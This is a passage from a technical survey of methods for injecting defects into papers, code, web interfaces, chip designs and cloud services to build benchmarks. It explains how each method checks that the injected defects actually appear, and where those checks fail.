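The 12 cm plot in the single-column paper is a mild case of an edit producing a different defect from the one intended, since the builder wanted a figure that was too large and got one that was slightly small. PaperFit-Bench has a more serious case. All thirteen edits target the appearance of the page, and Yu and colleagues state that a final check ensured the altered papers compile. Yet when they evaluated those papers without any repairs, only 58% compiled successfully and 82% could be turned into page images. (LaTeX can often produce pages despite errors.) The edits may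 have broken some papers, or the evaluation may have used a different build environment. Either way, 36 of the 200 papers had no page images for a repair system to use, so the system first had to fix a failure that belongs to none of the five classes.

The builder can discard an item like this or change the record to match what happened. Wang and colleagues plan for the symptoms of some defects to appear on a later screen, find that many appear immediately, and relabel those defects. Relabelling keeps usable items, but it also shifts the benchmark towards the defects that are easiest to produce. Only 8 of the 56 interaction defects in the finished benchmark appear away from the screen where the user triggers them.

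Side effects are common in LaTeX because a local change can move everything after it. Widening a plot from 8 cm to 12 cm also increases its height, for example from 6 cm to 9 cm, because LaTeX keeps the proportions. About seven lines of text then no longer fit in that column, so they move to the next one and push other lines out of it. A later figure may no longer fit on the page where the author discusses it, so LaTeX moves it to the following page. The paper may also end up a page over its limit, although the builder intended only to make one figure too wide.

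Only 37.5% of the altered papers in PaperFit-Bench met their target page count, although Yu and colleagues reduced the text height just 76 times. Some of the misses may be papers that produced no pages. But several other edits, such as pushing a figure onto its own page, can easily lengthen a paper.

A builder who leaves side effects out of the record will penalise a system for correctly reporting them. When one paper contains four or more edits, it can also be hard to tell which edit caused what. *BuggyMLE* reduced this problem by testing injected bugs one at a time. In a web application, one defect can hide another by blocking a page or overwriting data that the other needs. Wang and colleagues first verify each defect separately, then put the selected defects into one copy of the application and rerun every reproduction script. They remove any defect that no longer appears and repeat until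 all the remaining ones appear together.

### Errors that need several edits

A defect in a scientific argument may not be in any single place. *Not Search, but Scan* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents ScholScan, a benchmark of 1,800 questions about errors in 715 papers. Some of the errors come from reviewers' comments on rejected papers. For the rest, Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed edits to accepted papers. For errors within one paper, it was told to propose more than two small edits per error, each no longer than 20 words, and to spread them over different pages or paragraphs.

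One altered genetics paper gives three definitions of a promoter region, the stretch of DNA around the point where a cell starts to copy a gene. The region extends 2,000 bases either side of that point on page 4, 500 on page 11 and 1,000 on page 12. Each definition is reasonable on its own, but the defect is that they disagree, which makes the paper's results about promoters impossible to compare.

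For each edit, the record stores the page, a short nearby quotation, the old text and the new text. It also has an error category and an explanation of why the edits amount to an error. The explanation is essential because nobody could identify the defect from a single pair of old and new text.

Changing a number in one sentence may make it contradict the next, which would give the error away immediately. The instructions therefore allow "shadow patches", additional edits that disguise the error by keeping the surrounding text natural. The record lists shadow patches in the same way as the edits that carry the error, so only the explanation shows which are which.

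The evidence can even be in a document that nobody edited. For citation errors, the model changes what a paper reports about one of its sources, and the explanation has to quote both the paper and the source. One altered paper describes an earlier model as about as good as a standard baseline, but in the cited source the earlier model scores 5.842 on one dataset and the baseline scores 2.860, on a measure where higher is better.

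Coordinated edits can also produce the wrong defect. In a paper about the structure of a protein, Gemini changed the abstract and discussion to present the structure as the protein's active form. It recorded this as a conclusion that went beyond the evidence, and added a sentence to the methods to make the error less obvious. But the paper still contained repeated statements that the protein had nothing bound to it and that its activating molecule was unknown. The annotators discarded the item because they decided that the paper now contradicted itself, which belongs in a different category, and that the contradiction was too obvious to be realistic.

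Li and colleagues had annotators check each proposed error before inserting it into the paper. The record of each error therefore existed before the altered document, and the annotators could correct its category or explanation before the edit was made. They also generated each error for a separate copy of the paper, so injected errors could not interfere with one another.

### Comparison with mutation testing

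Mutation testing also separates a general rule, the operator, from its result, the mutant. But an operator describes only a change to the program's text, not its effect on behavior. An equivalent mutant, which behaves the same as the original program, is a nuisance for the tester, but its description is still correct. In a benchmark, the record of the intended defect would be false in this case, because it says the program will fail.

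| Method | General description | Concrete change | Expected failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation testing | Operator | One small change to the code | None stated |
| PaperFit-Bench | Kind of edit and defect class | Changes to the LaTeX source | Type of layout defect |
| *GUITAR-Bench* | Pattern drawn from real bug fixes | Edit written for the particular application | Symptom and a script to reproduce it |
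| ScholScan | Error category | Several coordinated changes to the text | Explanation of the error |

The *GUITAR-Bench* patterns are the closest to operators, since Wang and colleagues apply each one at many sites. However, an operator specifies the edit itself, while a pattern specifies the behaviour that should break and leaves the wording of the edit to a language model. Operators take few resources to apply, the same operator at the same place always produces the same mutant, and nobody has to judge whether the description is right.

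### What a separate record makes possible

A builder who records the intended defect separately from the edit can use different edits to produce the same defect. If every overwide figure in a benchmark came from `1.3\linewidth`, a system could find them all by searching the source for multipliers greater than 1, without looking at the pages. That search is much less useful if the builder also makes figures overwide with absolute widths and template changes.

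The builder can also reuse the description of the defect when an edit fails. If `\textwidth` has no effect, the builder can keep the type, target and symptom, and try `1.3\linewidth` instead. Wang and colleagues automate this by sending the diagnosis back to the language model when a defect doesn't appear, allowing it up to three attempts at the edit. Retrying helps the builder keep to the planned mix of defects, but it may favour edits with more obvious effects, since those are more likely to pass the check.

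Recording the defect separately also makes repairs easier to judge fairly. An author could fix the 12 cm plot by restoring `\linewidth`, setting the width to 8 cm, or letting the figure span both columns. A scorer who demanded the original line would reject two good repairs. Wang and colleagues accepted a repair if it reversed the edit exactly or made the application behave like the clean version. They gave a coding agent its own correct bug reports, and it repaired 67 of the 69 defects by this standard.

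The other two repairs show why the record needs both the symptom and the correct behaviour. In one, the reported defect was a "Reserve" button that did nothing. The agent made the button scroll to the list of rooms, but in the clean version it opens the checkout. The repair removed the symptom and was arguably sensible, but it didn't match the recorded behaviour. The agent had no way of knowing which behaviour the builder wanted.

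Finally, a description of a defect can be reused in other artifacts, even though the edit can't. An edit to line 88 of `results.tex` applies only to that file, but "figure wider than its column" can describe a defect in any paper with figures. Wang and colleagues had a model summarise real bug fixes and told it to leave out application-specific names when describing the expected behaviour and the user's actions. They could then use patterns from 22 projects to inject defects into 20 other applications.

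### When the record is wrong

The record has to be accurate because the builder grades every system against it, and automated checks don't catch every mistake. Wang and colleagues had people follow the reproduction steps for 103 defects that had already passed the automated comparison. Eight of the labels, or about 8%, turned out to be unreliable because the reviewers either couldn't trigger the defect or saw a symptom that didn't match the description.

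The error rate before any checking is probably much higher when a language model writes the record. Li and colleagues started with 3,500 candidates and discarded 1,700, partly to balance the categories. Among the 1,800 they kept, annotators revised 1,207 explanations, and in 1,141 cases they changed the category or edited the paper by hand. Not every revision corrected a false label. One explanation listed three passages that disagreed about the components of a protein complex, and the annotator removed the third because it was speculative. Still, two-thirds of the explanations needed revision, and a benchmark that used them unchanged would have contained many bad references to evidence and flawed arguments.

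A record can also be true but too vague to score against. Yu and colleagues give enlarged and shrunken graphics the same defect code. A scorer with only that code could tell a figure was the wrong size, but not whether a correct report should call it too big or too small.

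## Checking injected bugs by running the code

The differential check for a program runs the clean and altered versions on the same input. The right input is hard to find because many bugs affect only a few inputs. The strongest evidence is an input that the clean version handles correctly but that makes the altered version fail.

### An input that triggers the bug

Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues (2016) built LAVA (Large-scale Automated Vulnerability Addition), a system that injects bugs into programs and supplies, with each bug, an input that triggers it. They built it to evaluate security tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of altered inputs and wait for it to crash. Real bugs were too scarce. An earlier project had taken about six months to assemble 14 well-documented ones, whereas LAVA can inject a bug into a 13,000-line program in about 15 seconds.

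A simpler approach would be to weaken the code by rule, for example by replacing a copying function that limits the length of the text with one that doesn't. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues tried this on bash, a widely used command-line program, and bash crashed immediately. When a program doesn't crash, it is hard to tell which input, if any, would expose the weakness. LAVA therefore starts with an input the program already handles and works forward from it.

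1. It looks for spare bytes in the input. It runs the program and tracks where each byte goes, a technique called dynamic taint analysis. It counts how many of the program's decisions a byte has influenced, and how many layers of calculation separate a value in memory from the input. If both numbers are low, the value is close to a direct copy of some input bytes, and changing those bytes won't send the program down a different path.
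2. It looks for a later operation that could corrupt memory, such as copying a block of data.
3. It adds code that lets the spare value corrupt that operation, but only if the value equals a chosen constant.

Here is a simplified version of their example, written in C:

```c
void copy_record(int a, int b, int n, char *src, char *dst) {
    if (a != 7) return;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) inspect(src[i]);
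    memcpy(dst, src, n);
    // altered: memcpy(dst + (b == 0x6c617661) * b, src, n);
}
```

Suppose `a`, `b` and `n` each come directly from four bytes of the input file. `a` determines whether the function continues, and `n` determines how many times the loop runs, so changing either would alter the program's path. Nothing depends on `b`, so it is a good trigger.

In C, a true comparison equals 1 and a false one equals 0, so for almost every input the altered line adds zero to the destination and copies the data to the right place. If `b` equals the constant, which is the code for the letters "lava", the program tries to write about 1.8 billion bytes away from the intended address. A random four-byte value would match the constant about once in 4.3 billion attempts.

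LAVA then compiles the altered program, puts the constant into the four spare bytes of the original input, and runs the program on that input. If the program crashes, LAVA keeps the bug and the input. The original run already showed that execution reaches the altered line. The constant produces the wrong state, and the crash shows that the wrong state has a visible effect.

A failed check doesn't prove that a bug can't be triggered. LAVA-M, the best-known collection of LAVA bugs, contains some that its creators couldn't trigger. *V-Fuzz* (2019) describes a fuzzer that later triggered several of them.

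### What happened to LAVA's benchmark

Many popular bug finders initially detected only 2% of LAVA's bugs, according to *Building a Better Computer Bug Finder*, a news article from NYU Tandon, the engineering school where Dolan-Gavitt taught. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) later used more than 80 years of processor time to run eight fuzzers on LAVA-M and on 16 programs from Rode0day, a bug-finding competition that uses injected bugs. Three fuzzers, including the long-established AFL, could each find most of the LAVA-M bugs within two hours. They concluded that researchers should stop using LAVA-M to evaluate fuzzers.

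The weakness was that each bug's trigger constant is stored in the compiled program, so a tester can extract all the program's constants and give them to the fuzzer as a list of values to try. In 24-hour runs on the Rode0day programs, AFL found 15 of 861 bugs without such a list and 655 with it. A fuzzer's score on these bugs therefore depended heavily on whether someone supplied the list, which has little to do with how well the fuzzer explores a program.

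Bundt and colleagues extended LAVA with triggers that combine three spare values, such as *xy* − *z* = *C*, where *C* is a constant. Some fuzzers got around the added difficulty by setting *x* and *y* to 0, which leaves −*z* = *C*, a condition no harder to satisfy than LAVA's original trigger.

Requiring a triggering input also limits where the bugs can go. To meet this requirement, LAVA places bugs only on paths that the program takes for one of the starting inputs, and Bundt and colleagues found that injected bugs were concentrated near the code that fuzzers reach most easily. Another mode of LAVA places bugs at the edge of the code that any known input has reached, but it can't supply an input that triggers them. One Rode0day program, a JPEG decoder, contains 97 such bugs, and the fuzzers found only one of them across all the experiments. The other 96 may be very hard to find or impossible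 to trigger, and benchmark builders can't use a bug without knowing which.

### A test that used to pass

Many code repositories come with tests, which a builder can use instead of constructing a new input for each bug. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, did this for 128 Python repositories. They were producing training tasks for coding agents, but a benchmark builder could use the same check. They first made sure that more than 80% of each repository's tests passed, then created candidate bugs in five ways:

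| Method | How it creates a candidate | Share that break a test | Number kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine | Merges candidates from the same file or module | 96.9% | 10,092 |
| LM Modify | Asks a language model to put a bug into a function | 56.0% | 17,887 |
| Procedural | Changes the code by rule, such as by removing a loop | 40.2% | 15,641 |
| LM Rewrite | Asks a model to write a function again from its header and description | 35.0% | 4,173 |
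| PR Mirror | Asks a model to undo a past change to the repository | 33.8% | 2,344 |

Yang and colleagues apply each candidate to the clean repository, run the tests, and keep it only if at least one test that used to pass now fails. They call such tests "fail-to-pass" because a correct repair should make them pass again. They also discard any candidate that makes the tests run for more than two minutes.

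Keeping only edits that make a test fail gives good evidence that each bug is real, but it misses bugs that no test triggers. Suppose a repository has a function that identifies leap years, and its tests try only 2023 and 2024. One edit removes the exception for century years, so the function wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. Another edit swaps the order of two conditions without changing the function's behavior. The tests pass in both cases, so the builder discards both edits, although the first is a real bug.

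Yang and colleagues say they lost some candidates because the tests didn't cover the changed code, and others because the change caused no relevant problem. They don't say how many belong to each group. Their yields imply that they started with about 100,000 candidates and discarded about half, so the discards could include many real bugs.

The methods also differ too much for their yields to show how well each one creates bugs. In LM Rewrite, the model is never told to add a bug, so the 35% is the share of functions that it accidentally got wrong in a way the tests detected. PR Mirror starts from every past change to a Python file, and many of those changes didn't fix anything. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) uses only bug fixes, which it reverses to train a model that injects similar bugs into new code.

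LM Modify has the highest yield of the methods that start from scratch, partly because its prompt tells the model to break existing tests. The prompt also suggests particular mistakes, including starting a loop at 1 instead of 0, the fault in the zero-counting function described earlier. Asking for broken tests saves computation, but it probably also favours the kinds of bug that tests already catch.

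Combine's 96.9% pass rate is less impressive than it looks, because a merged candidate passes the check if any one of its parts breaks a test. The check alone can't show that the other parts have any effect.

### When the failure is a worse score

A machine-learning program can run without an error and still produce a worse model. Wu and colleagues therefore accept an injection in *BuggyMLE* only if the program crashes or its score worsens by more than three standard deviations of the clean version's variation, or by at least 10% if nobody has measured that variation. The injection must also meet its quota of changed code, and a program that finishes must still produce a valid score. If an injection fails a check, the agent that wrote it receives a diagnosis and can try again, up to five times.

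Suppose the clean version of a program has an average accuracy of 0.900 over several runs, with a standard deviation of 0.004. The altered version must score below

0.900 − 3 × 0.004 = 0.888

An altered version that scores 0.885 is accepted, but one that scores 0.893 is rejected because it is only 1.75 standard deviations below the average, and a clean run could plausibly score that low. The rejected version may still contain a real bug with a small effect, but a single run can't distinguish that effect from chance. If nobody had measured the variation, the 10% rule would set the threshold at 0.810 and reject both versions.

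The three-standard-deviation rule lets few inert edits through. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the builder knows the standard deviation exactly, an inert edit falls below the threshold about once in 740 runs. In practice, the builder estimates the standard deviation from a limited number of runs, and each retry gives an inert edit another chance to pass.

Whether a bug counts as having an effect depends on the choice of score as well as the threshold. A machine-learning program usually reports a validation score, which it calculates on data held out during development. Competitions grade the program's predictions on separate test data. In one *BuggyMLE* repository, a bug shifts the labels by one position when the program writes its final predictions. The validation score remains 0.953, but the test score falls to 0.017. A builder who compared only validation scores would discard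 this bug as having no effect.

### Finding out which edits did the damage

An injection can contain dozens of edits, and the acceptance rule shows only that together they made the program worse. Wu and colleagues therefore use another AI agent, called the oracle, to test the edits separately. It collects the differences between the clean and altered code, matches them with the injecting agent's log, and drops any logged edit that isn't in the code. It then works in two passes.

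1. Starting from the altered repository, it undoes the edits cumulatively, beginning with those most likely to matter, such as changes to the training objective or the labels. It reruns the program after each step and stops when the score returns to the clean version's normal range.
2. Starting from the clean repository each time, it applies one edit alone and runs the program. An edit that causes a crash or a significantly worse score is a verified bug. An edit that has no significant effect is a decoy. The oracle gives a separate label to edits that improve the score.

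An invented example shows why the first pass isn't enough. The clean program again scores 0.900, with a normal range of 0.888 to 0.912, and the injecting agent makes four edits:

| Edit | Score with only this edit | Label after the second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels so that they no longer match the inputs | 0.500 | Verified bug |
| Drop a fifth of the training data | 0.880 | Verified bug |
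| Train the model for longer | 0.920 | Improvement |
| Reword a log message | 0.900 | Decoy |

With all four edits in place, the program scores about 0.500, because a model can't learn from shuffled labels however much data it has. In the first pass, the oracle restores the labels. If the missing data and the longer training cancel out, the score returns to 0.900 and the pass ends with one bug found. If the oracle stopped there, it would treat the other three edits as having no effect. The second pass finds the missing-data bug, which the shuffled labels had masked and the longer training had offset.

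The second pass can also miss defects that depend on a combination of edits. Suppose the clean program rescales its inputs twice, and two edits each remove one of the rescaling steps. Either edit is harmless alone because the other step still works, but together they ruin the score. The second pass would label both edits as decoys, while the first pass would show that reverting either edit fixes the program. However, Wu and colleagues keep a bug in their training tasks only if it worsens the score by itself, so they exclude these defects.

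Undoing every recorded edit also shows whether the record is complete. If the score doesn't recover, something else must have changed. For all 22 competitions in the benchmark, the official score returned to within 0.007% of the clean score.

Testing the patches separately removed many inert edits. The benchmark's original pool contained 364 injected patches, each made up of one or more edits. When Wu and colleagues applied them one at a time, 94 changed either nothing or only the validation score, and another three changed the test score too little to count. More than a quarter of the patches therefore had no meaningful effect on the result that the benchmark grades. Counting every patch as a bug would have penalised systems for leaving harmless code alone. A few of these harmless patches remain in the finished benchmark as decoys, but the list of bugs that a system has to fix excludes confirmed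 decoys.

### Bugs in chip designs

Chip designers write code in a hardware language to describe a circuit's behaviour at the register-transfer level, then simulate and test the design before manufacture. *BugGen* (Jasper, Luu and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to inject bugs into this code. It accepts a bug if the design still compiles and at least one existing test fails. It produced 500 different bugs from five parts of OpenTitan, an open-source chip design, at 17.7 an hour, more than five times as fast as a typical expert.

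They also report 104 bugs that OpenTitan's tests failed to detect, and present them as evidence of gaps in those tests. Finding such gaps is the traditional purpose of mutation testing. Someone building a benchmark would normally discard these bugs, because no failing test shows that they are bugs.

*BugGen* can make this loss worse. Jasper and colleagues instruct the model that chooses where to inject a bug to avoid regions where earlier bugs consistently went undetected. This saves simulation time but moves the bugs towards code that already has good tests. Users can turn the instruction off when they want to evaluate the tests.

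*BugGen 2.0* (Luu, Quinn and colleagues, 2026) handles undetected bugs differently. Ordinary software chooses the place and type of each change, and the language model writes only the edit. Each time an edit doesn't compile or leaves the text unchanged, the software becomes less likely to choose that type of change again. If the edit compiles but too few tests fail, the software leaves the probability unchanged, because the tests may be at fault rather than the edit. The software is also designed to spread the edits across each file.

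Luu and colleagues also required at least two failing tests instead of one. In one run on OpenTitan's encryption block, 23 of the 163 candidates that compiled caused fewer than two tests to fail. But a candidate can contain up to three edits, and the rule applies to the candidate as a whole. One edit could cause both test failures while the other two do nothing, which is the problem Wu and colleagues address with their second pass.

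Simulating a chip is slow, so once *BugGen 2.0* has an accepted bug, it generates variants by making different edits at the same location. It simulates some of them and uses the results to estimate how many of the rest would make a test fail. This avoided 63.6% of the variant simulations for the encryption block and 33.9% for a processor called FabScalar. When Luu and colleagues later simulated all the variants, 77.7% made a test fail for the encryption block and 95.2% for FabScalar. For FabScalar, where they could compare the figures directly, the estimate was off by 1.09%.

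An accurate estimate of the total doesn't show which bugs work, though. If a builder added 100 unsimulated variants from the encryption block to a benchmark, about 22 would probably not qualify, and the builder wouldn't know which ones. Luu and colleagues report measured and estimated results separately, so a builder could keep only the bugs with measured results.

### Faults in a running cloud service

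A cloud platform consists of many programs that send one another requests, so the effects of a fault in one may appear in another, or disappear when another program handles the error. In *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) injected faults into OpenStack, an open-source cloud platform. They targeted Nova, which runs virtual machines, and Cinder, which provides their storage volumes. Two language models trained on 5,007 real Python bugs wrote some of the faults, and an older tool, ProFIPy, created the others by applying rules.

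For each of 122 faults, De Rosa and colleagues deployed the altered code and ran the same sequence of operations. Each run started a virtual machine, attached a storage volume, wrote data to it and read the data back, restarted the machine, and deleted everything. They used four sources of evidence: error responses from the platform, checks inside the virtual machine, warnings in the logs, and a record of which code had run.

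The altered code ran in 116 of the 122 cases, but the checks detected a failure in only 65 of those. A builder who checked only that execution reached the fault would have accepted the other 51 faults without evidence of a failure. For each of those 51, the results don't show whether OpenStack handled the error, the fault affects only operations that the sequence didn't include, or the new code is equivalent to the old.

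The language models had a higher activation rate overall, but they had also altered a different set of functions. On the 37 functions that all three injectors altered, the results were close:

| Injector | Altered code ran | Detected failure |
|---|---|---|
| ProFIPy | 34 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 36 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 37 | 22 |

The kinds of failure differed more. On the 20 shared functions in Nova, DeepSeek-Coder's faults crashed a service at startup six times, Qwen2.5-Coder's five times, and ProFIPy's once. ProFIPy caused seven silent failures, in which the platform reports success but leaves something unusable, while Qwen2.5-Coder caused four and DeepSeek-Coder two. These numbers are small, and De Rosa and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive. They suggest that the models tend to make broader changes that stop a service outright, while ProFIPy's small edits let it continue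 with bad data.

A bug that fails silently is easy to mistake for an edit that has no effect. In one case, Qwen2.5-Coder altered the code that attaches a storage volume. OpenStack reported that the volume was attached, but the virtual machine couldn't use it. De Rosa and colleagues detected the fault only because their test tried to write data to the volume and read it back.

A failure can also appear in a different service from the fault. All five detected failures from ProFIPy's faults in Cinder affected another part of the platform, whereas most failures from the two language models' faults stayed within Cinder. To catch failures that spread, a builder has to check the whole platform, including services whose code nobody changed.

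De Rosa and colleagues recommend checking four properties of every injected fault: the code can be deployed, the edit stays within its intended scope and preserves the function's interface, the altered code runs, and running it has an observable effect. Their own filter for the model-written faults checked only the first before deployment. It confirmed that each model had returned a changed function compatible with OpenStack's old version of Python, but not that the model had made only one change. Some of the faults may therefore contain several unrelated edits, and a benchmark that listed each of those as one bug would describe them inaccurately even when the failures were real.

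## Checking visible defects by rendering documents and interfaces

A test suite rarely catches a button that has turned white on a white page, because the code behind the button still works. To check a defect like this, the benchmark builder has to render the source of the clean and altered versions into the pages or screens a person would see, then compare them.

### Why reading the source is not enough

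Mehta and colleagues found that they couldn't trust the model that injected violations of design principles into their web pages. It often added a comment that browsers don't display, some dummy text, or a change too subtle to notice, and still reported success.

A reader of the source would spot the comment, but the effect of a real style change is harder to predict because many rules can apply to the same element and override one another. Wanscher, Lorensen and colleagues (2026), in *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair*, met this problem when they asked small language models to make live websites more accessible by writing extra style rules. The models received the existing rules but never saw the page. In 100 trials with five models, 24 pages improved, 20 got worse, and 56 had the same number of violations as before. In some of those 56, the model may have written no usable rules. But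 a model given only the source has to guess which text colour will end up on which background, whether it is repairing defects or injecting them.

Rendering a damaged page doesn't show whether the defect is visible unless somebody compares it with the clean page. *WebCompass* (Lei, Che and colleagues, 2026) is a web-coding benchmark that includes 600 repair tasks. A language model damages a working website, for example by making one element cover another, and the tested model has to repair it. Automated checks confirm that each site renders without a fatal error and that the stored repair exactly reverses the injected edits, but not that the defect is visible. For example, the injecting model might lower a menu's `z-index`, the number that decides which of two overlapping elements is on top. If nothing overlaps the menu, the page looks the same as before and still passes both checks. A language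 model also screened the tasks and experts reviewed all of them, which probably caught some of these cases, but the reviewers' listed duties don't include comparing the page before and after the edit.

### Inject, render, compare

Mehta and colleagues check every violation in a loop:

1. The teacher model receives screenshots of the page, its full source and instructions for one kind of violation. It returns the altered source and, separately, an explanation of what it changed. Keeping the explanation out of the source prevents comments from giving the violation away.
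2. A browser renders the altered page and takes new screenshots.
3. The teacher compares the source and screenshots of both versions and decides whether the violation is present and noticeable.
4. If it isn't, the teacher tries again, up to three times. After that, the pipeline drops this kind of violation for the page.

The instructions for hiding that an element is clickable describe how earlier attempts failed. In some, the teacher removed a button's background colour but left its border, rounded corners and hover effect, so it still looked like a button. In others, it changed only one button. The revised instructions require it to remove every such cue from at least three elements.

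Some violations don't show up in a screenshot. For example, if a page declares the wrong language, it looks the same, but screen readers, which read pages aloud, mispronounce the text. Mehta and colleagues use a program instead of the teacher to make purely mechanical changes, such as altering the declared language.

The pipeline adds one to three violations to each page, one at a time. In the finished set, about 45% of pages have one violation, 22% have two and 33% have three. After each addition, the pipeline renders the page again and checks the new violation along with the earlier ones, because a later edit can undo an earlier one. For example, a page might first get a bright "Subscribe" button beside a barely visible "No thanks" link, which steers users towards subscribing. If the next edit makes the page's buttons look like plain text, "Subscribe" no longer stands out and the first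 violation is gone.

### Replaying the same actions on both versions

Some defects appear only after someone clicks or types something, so a screenshot of the first page does not show them. Wang and colleagues therefore start the clean and altered versions of an application from the same stored data and run the same reproduction script on both.

Starting both versions from the same state prevents false results. One defect stops a discussion page from counting a newly posted reply. After the script posts a reply, the clean version shows two replies and the altered version shows one. If the altered version had started with an extra reply left over from an earlier run, both would have shown two, and the defect would have seemed to have no effect.

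A program first compares the two rendered pages element by element. If they are identical, it opens the screen where the symptom should appear, leaves the current screen and comes back, and reloads the page. Leaving and returning can expose a change that the application displayed but never stored in its working memory, while reloading can expose one that seemed to be saved but wasn't.

Sometimes the script can no longer find the element it should click, which can happen because of the injected edit. An AI agent then uses the current screenshot to repair only the failed step. At the end, a vision-language model (which takes images as well as text) compares screenshots of the two versions. It accepts the defect only if it can identify a difference that matches the symptom in the defect record. Accepting any difference might let in a defect other than the intended one.

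This last decision still depends on a model, so Wang and colleagues added the human check that rejected eight of the 103 defects and left 95. They divided the 20 applications into six groups and assigned two of six reviewers to each. The reviewers in each pair worked independently. They agreed on 85% of the defects, and another person settled the rest.

The 85% agreement is less reassuring than it sounds. If both reviewers had passed 92% of the defects at random, they would have agreed about this often by chance:

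0.92² + 0.08² ≈ 0.85

Agreement beyond chance depends on how many defects each reviewer passed. If each had passed 85%, chance agreement would be about 75%, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, would be about 0.4. Whatever the pass rates, the pairs disagreed on roughly 15 defects, nearly twice as many as eventually failed, so a single reviewer per defect would have been a weak safeguard.

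### How inert defects limit the score

Inert defects put a ceiling on detection scores. Suppose a benchmark lists *N* defects and a share *q* of them never appear. A perfect tester finds all the defects that do appear, so its recall is

*N*(1 − *q*) / *N* = 1 − *q*

A tester that finds a share *r* of the visible defects scores *r*(1 − *q*).

If Wang and colleagues had kept the eight failures, *q* would have been 8/103, or 7.8%, and the ceiling 92.2%. Their strongest agent found 69 of the 95 confirmed defects, so its recall would have fallen from 72.6% to 67.0%. This assumes that no report could have matched any of the eight, which is probably slightly pessimistic, since some may have failed only because the symptom differed from its description.

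The ceiling scales every system's score by the same factor, so it doesn't change their order, but it can mislead people about what the scores mean. If the best systems reach 92% and the remaining 8% of defects are inert, readers may think those defects are merely hard and that future models might find them. Inert defects can also make one category look harder than another. If five of a benchmark's 20 layout defects are inert, a perfect tester scores 75% on layout, and a reader could easily conclude that it is bad at judging layouts.

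A builder who used the same pipeline without human reviewers couldn't assume that *q* was exactly 7.8%. With only 103 defects, the observed failures are consistent with a true rate of about 4% to 15%.

In a repair benchmark, by contrast, edits that have no effect inflate scores. The altered version already behaves correctly, so a system that changes nothing passes. If a share *q* of the edits has no effect, every system that doesn't break anything scores at least *q*.

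### Which layout defects were checked

A LaTeX document can compile and still look wrong. Yu and colleagues report a case in which their own repair system produced a paper that compiled and had the required 13 pages, but the pages were greyed out and unusable.

Their benchmark nevertheless relies heavily on compilation. Only six of the 13 kinds of edit had a check for the defect itself, such as a compiler warning, a changed page count or an inspection of the layout:

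| Check | Kinds of edit, with times used | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Defect confirmed after compiling | Single stranded lines (59), gap on the last page (16), gap inside a column (13), over-long formula (80), new template with unsuitable image widths (76), new template with less text height (76) | 320 |
| Compilation only | White space before the bibliography (72), float moved to its own page (50), enlarged graphic (48), shrunken graphic (51), table scaled with `\resizebox` (73), widened table (79), long unbreakable string (68) | 441 |

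The defect-level checks cover 320 of the 761 injected defects, or 42%. Many of the other 441 defects were probably injected successfully, but these checks can't show which ones.

Yu and colleagues could have checked another 195 edits with almost no extra work by looking for LaTeX "overfull" warnings that appear only in the altered version. This would have brought the total to 515, or 68%. LaTeX normally logs this warning when something is wider than the space available, so enlarged graphics, widened tables and long strings should usually trigger it. Yu and colleagues mention such warnings as one form of evidence. A warning doesn't prove that a defect is noticeable, since the overflow may be too small to see, but it is much better evidence than a successful compile.

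The `\resizebox` edits are harder to check this way because a scaled table fits its column and causes no warning. The defect is that its font size no longer matches that of other tables. If a table is naturally 8.1 cm wide and the edit scales it to an 8 cm column, the text shrinks by about 1%, which nobody would notice. If the table is 12 cm wide, the text shrinks by a third. The same edit can therefore be unnoticeable in one paper and obvious in another, so the builder has to measure the font size or look at the page.

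Even the compile check is in doubt, since only 58% of the unrepaired papers compiled in the evaluation and 82% produced page images. Yu and colleagues write that their final verification also ensured that the visual defects appear, but this is hard to reconcile with a list that gives only a compile check for seven kinds of edit.

The appendices don't define compile success in a way that explains the low rates. However, the scoring rules penalise papers that are "compile-dirty but renderable", which suggests that compile success in the evaluation means compiling without errors, while the earlier check may have required only a PDF. That would explain why 48 papers produced page images without counting as compiled, but not why another 36 produced no page images.

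A difference in build environments might have caused the failures. Yu and colleagues compiled the papers for evaluation with what they call the local TeX toolchain, which may not match the "controlled build environment" in which they screened the originals. Compiling the 200 clean papers with the local toolchain would show whether the edits or the toolchain caused the failures.

### Comparing the text of two documents

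To recognise edits that don't change a document's output, Venkateshmurthy compiles the clean and altered versions, extracts the text from both PDFs, and removes differences in spacing. If the remaining text is identical, the method treats the edit as the document counterpart of an equivalent mutant.

Venkateshmurthy tested this method on 120 pairs of documents with known answers. Some pairs differed only in spacing or comments, while others differed in their text, mathematics or setup commands. The method had a recall of 1.0, so it identified every edit that had no effect. Its precision was 0.88, so 12% of the edits it classified as equivalent had changed the document.

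In this test, the method discarded some real defects but let no inert edits through. For a benchmark builder, losing a real defect is better than keeping an inert edit. The method did worst on edits to the preamble, the commands at the top of a LaTeX file that set things like fonts and margins, because these edits can change a document's appearance without changing its words.

Comparing extracted text would miss most layout defects. A figure that runs into the next column or a table in tiny type usually leaves the words in the PDF unchanged, so the method would classify either edit as equivalent and discard it. The comparison also fails when a document has no extractable text, as with some files that contain only graphics. Two empty texts always match, so every edit that compiles would appear to have no effect.

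Venkateshmurthy's benchmark mostly avoids these problems because its defects are meant to stop compilation, which is easy to check. Every clean version of the 7,007 documents used in the evaluation compiled, but so did 5.7% of the versions with injected defects. A system that returned every defective version unchanged would therefore score 5.7% if it were graded only on whether its output compiled.

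These cases are concentrated in Markdown, a simple text format, and among operators whose edits may still compile. Markdown converters accept almost anything. If someone leaves out the marker that ends a code block, the converter usually treats the rest of the document as code and reports no error. The evaluation covered about 400 Markdown documents, and 5.7% of 7,007 is also about 400. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that few of the Markdown edits stopped the converter. The models' usable answers for Markdown documents converted 99.9% of the time, but this may therefore be weak evidence of their ability to repair Markdown.

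### Measuring the page instead of judging it

Some visible properties have numerical definitions, so a program can measure them directly. Wanscher and colleagues built a web page auditor that does this, using two rules from axe-core, an open-source accessibility checker, to test the contrast of text and whether links stand out from the text around them. Five further checks measure the rendered page. One narrows the browser window to 320 pixels and tests whether the user would have to scroll sideways.

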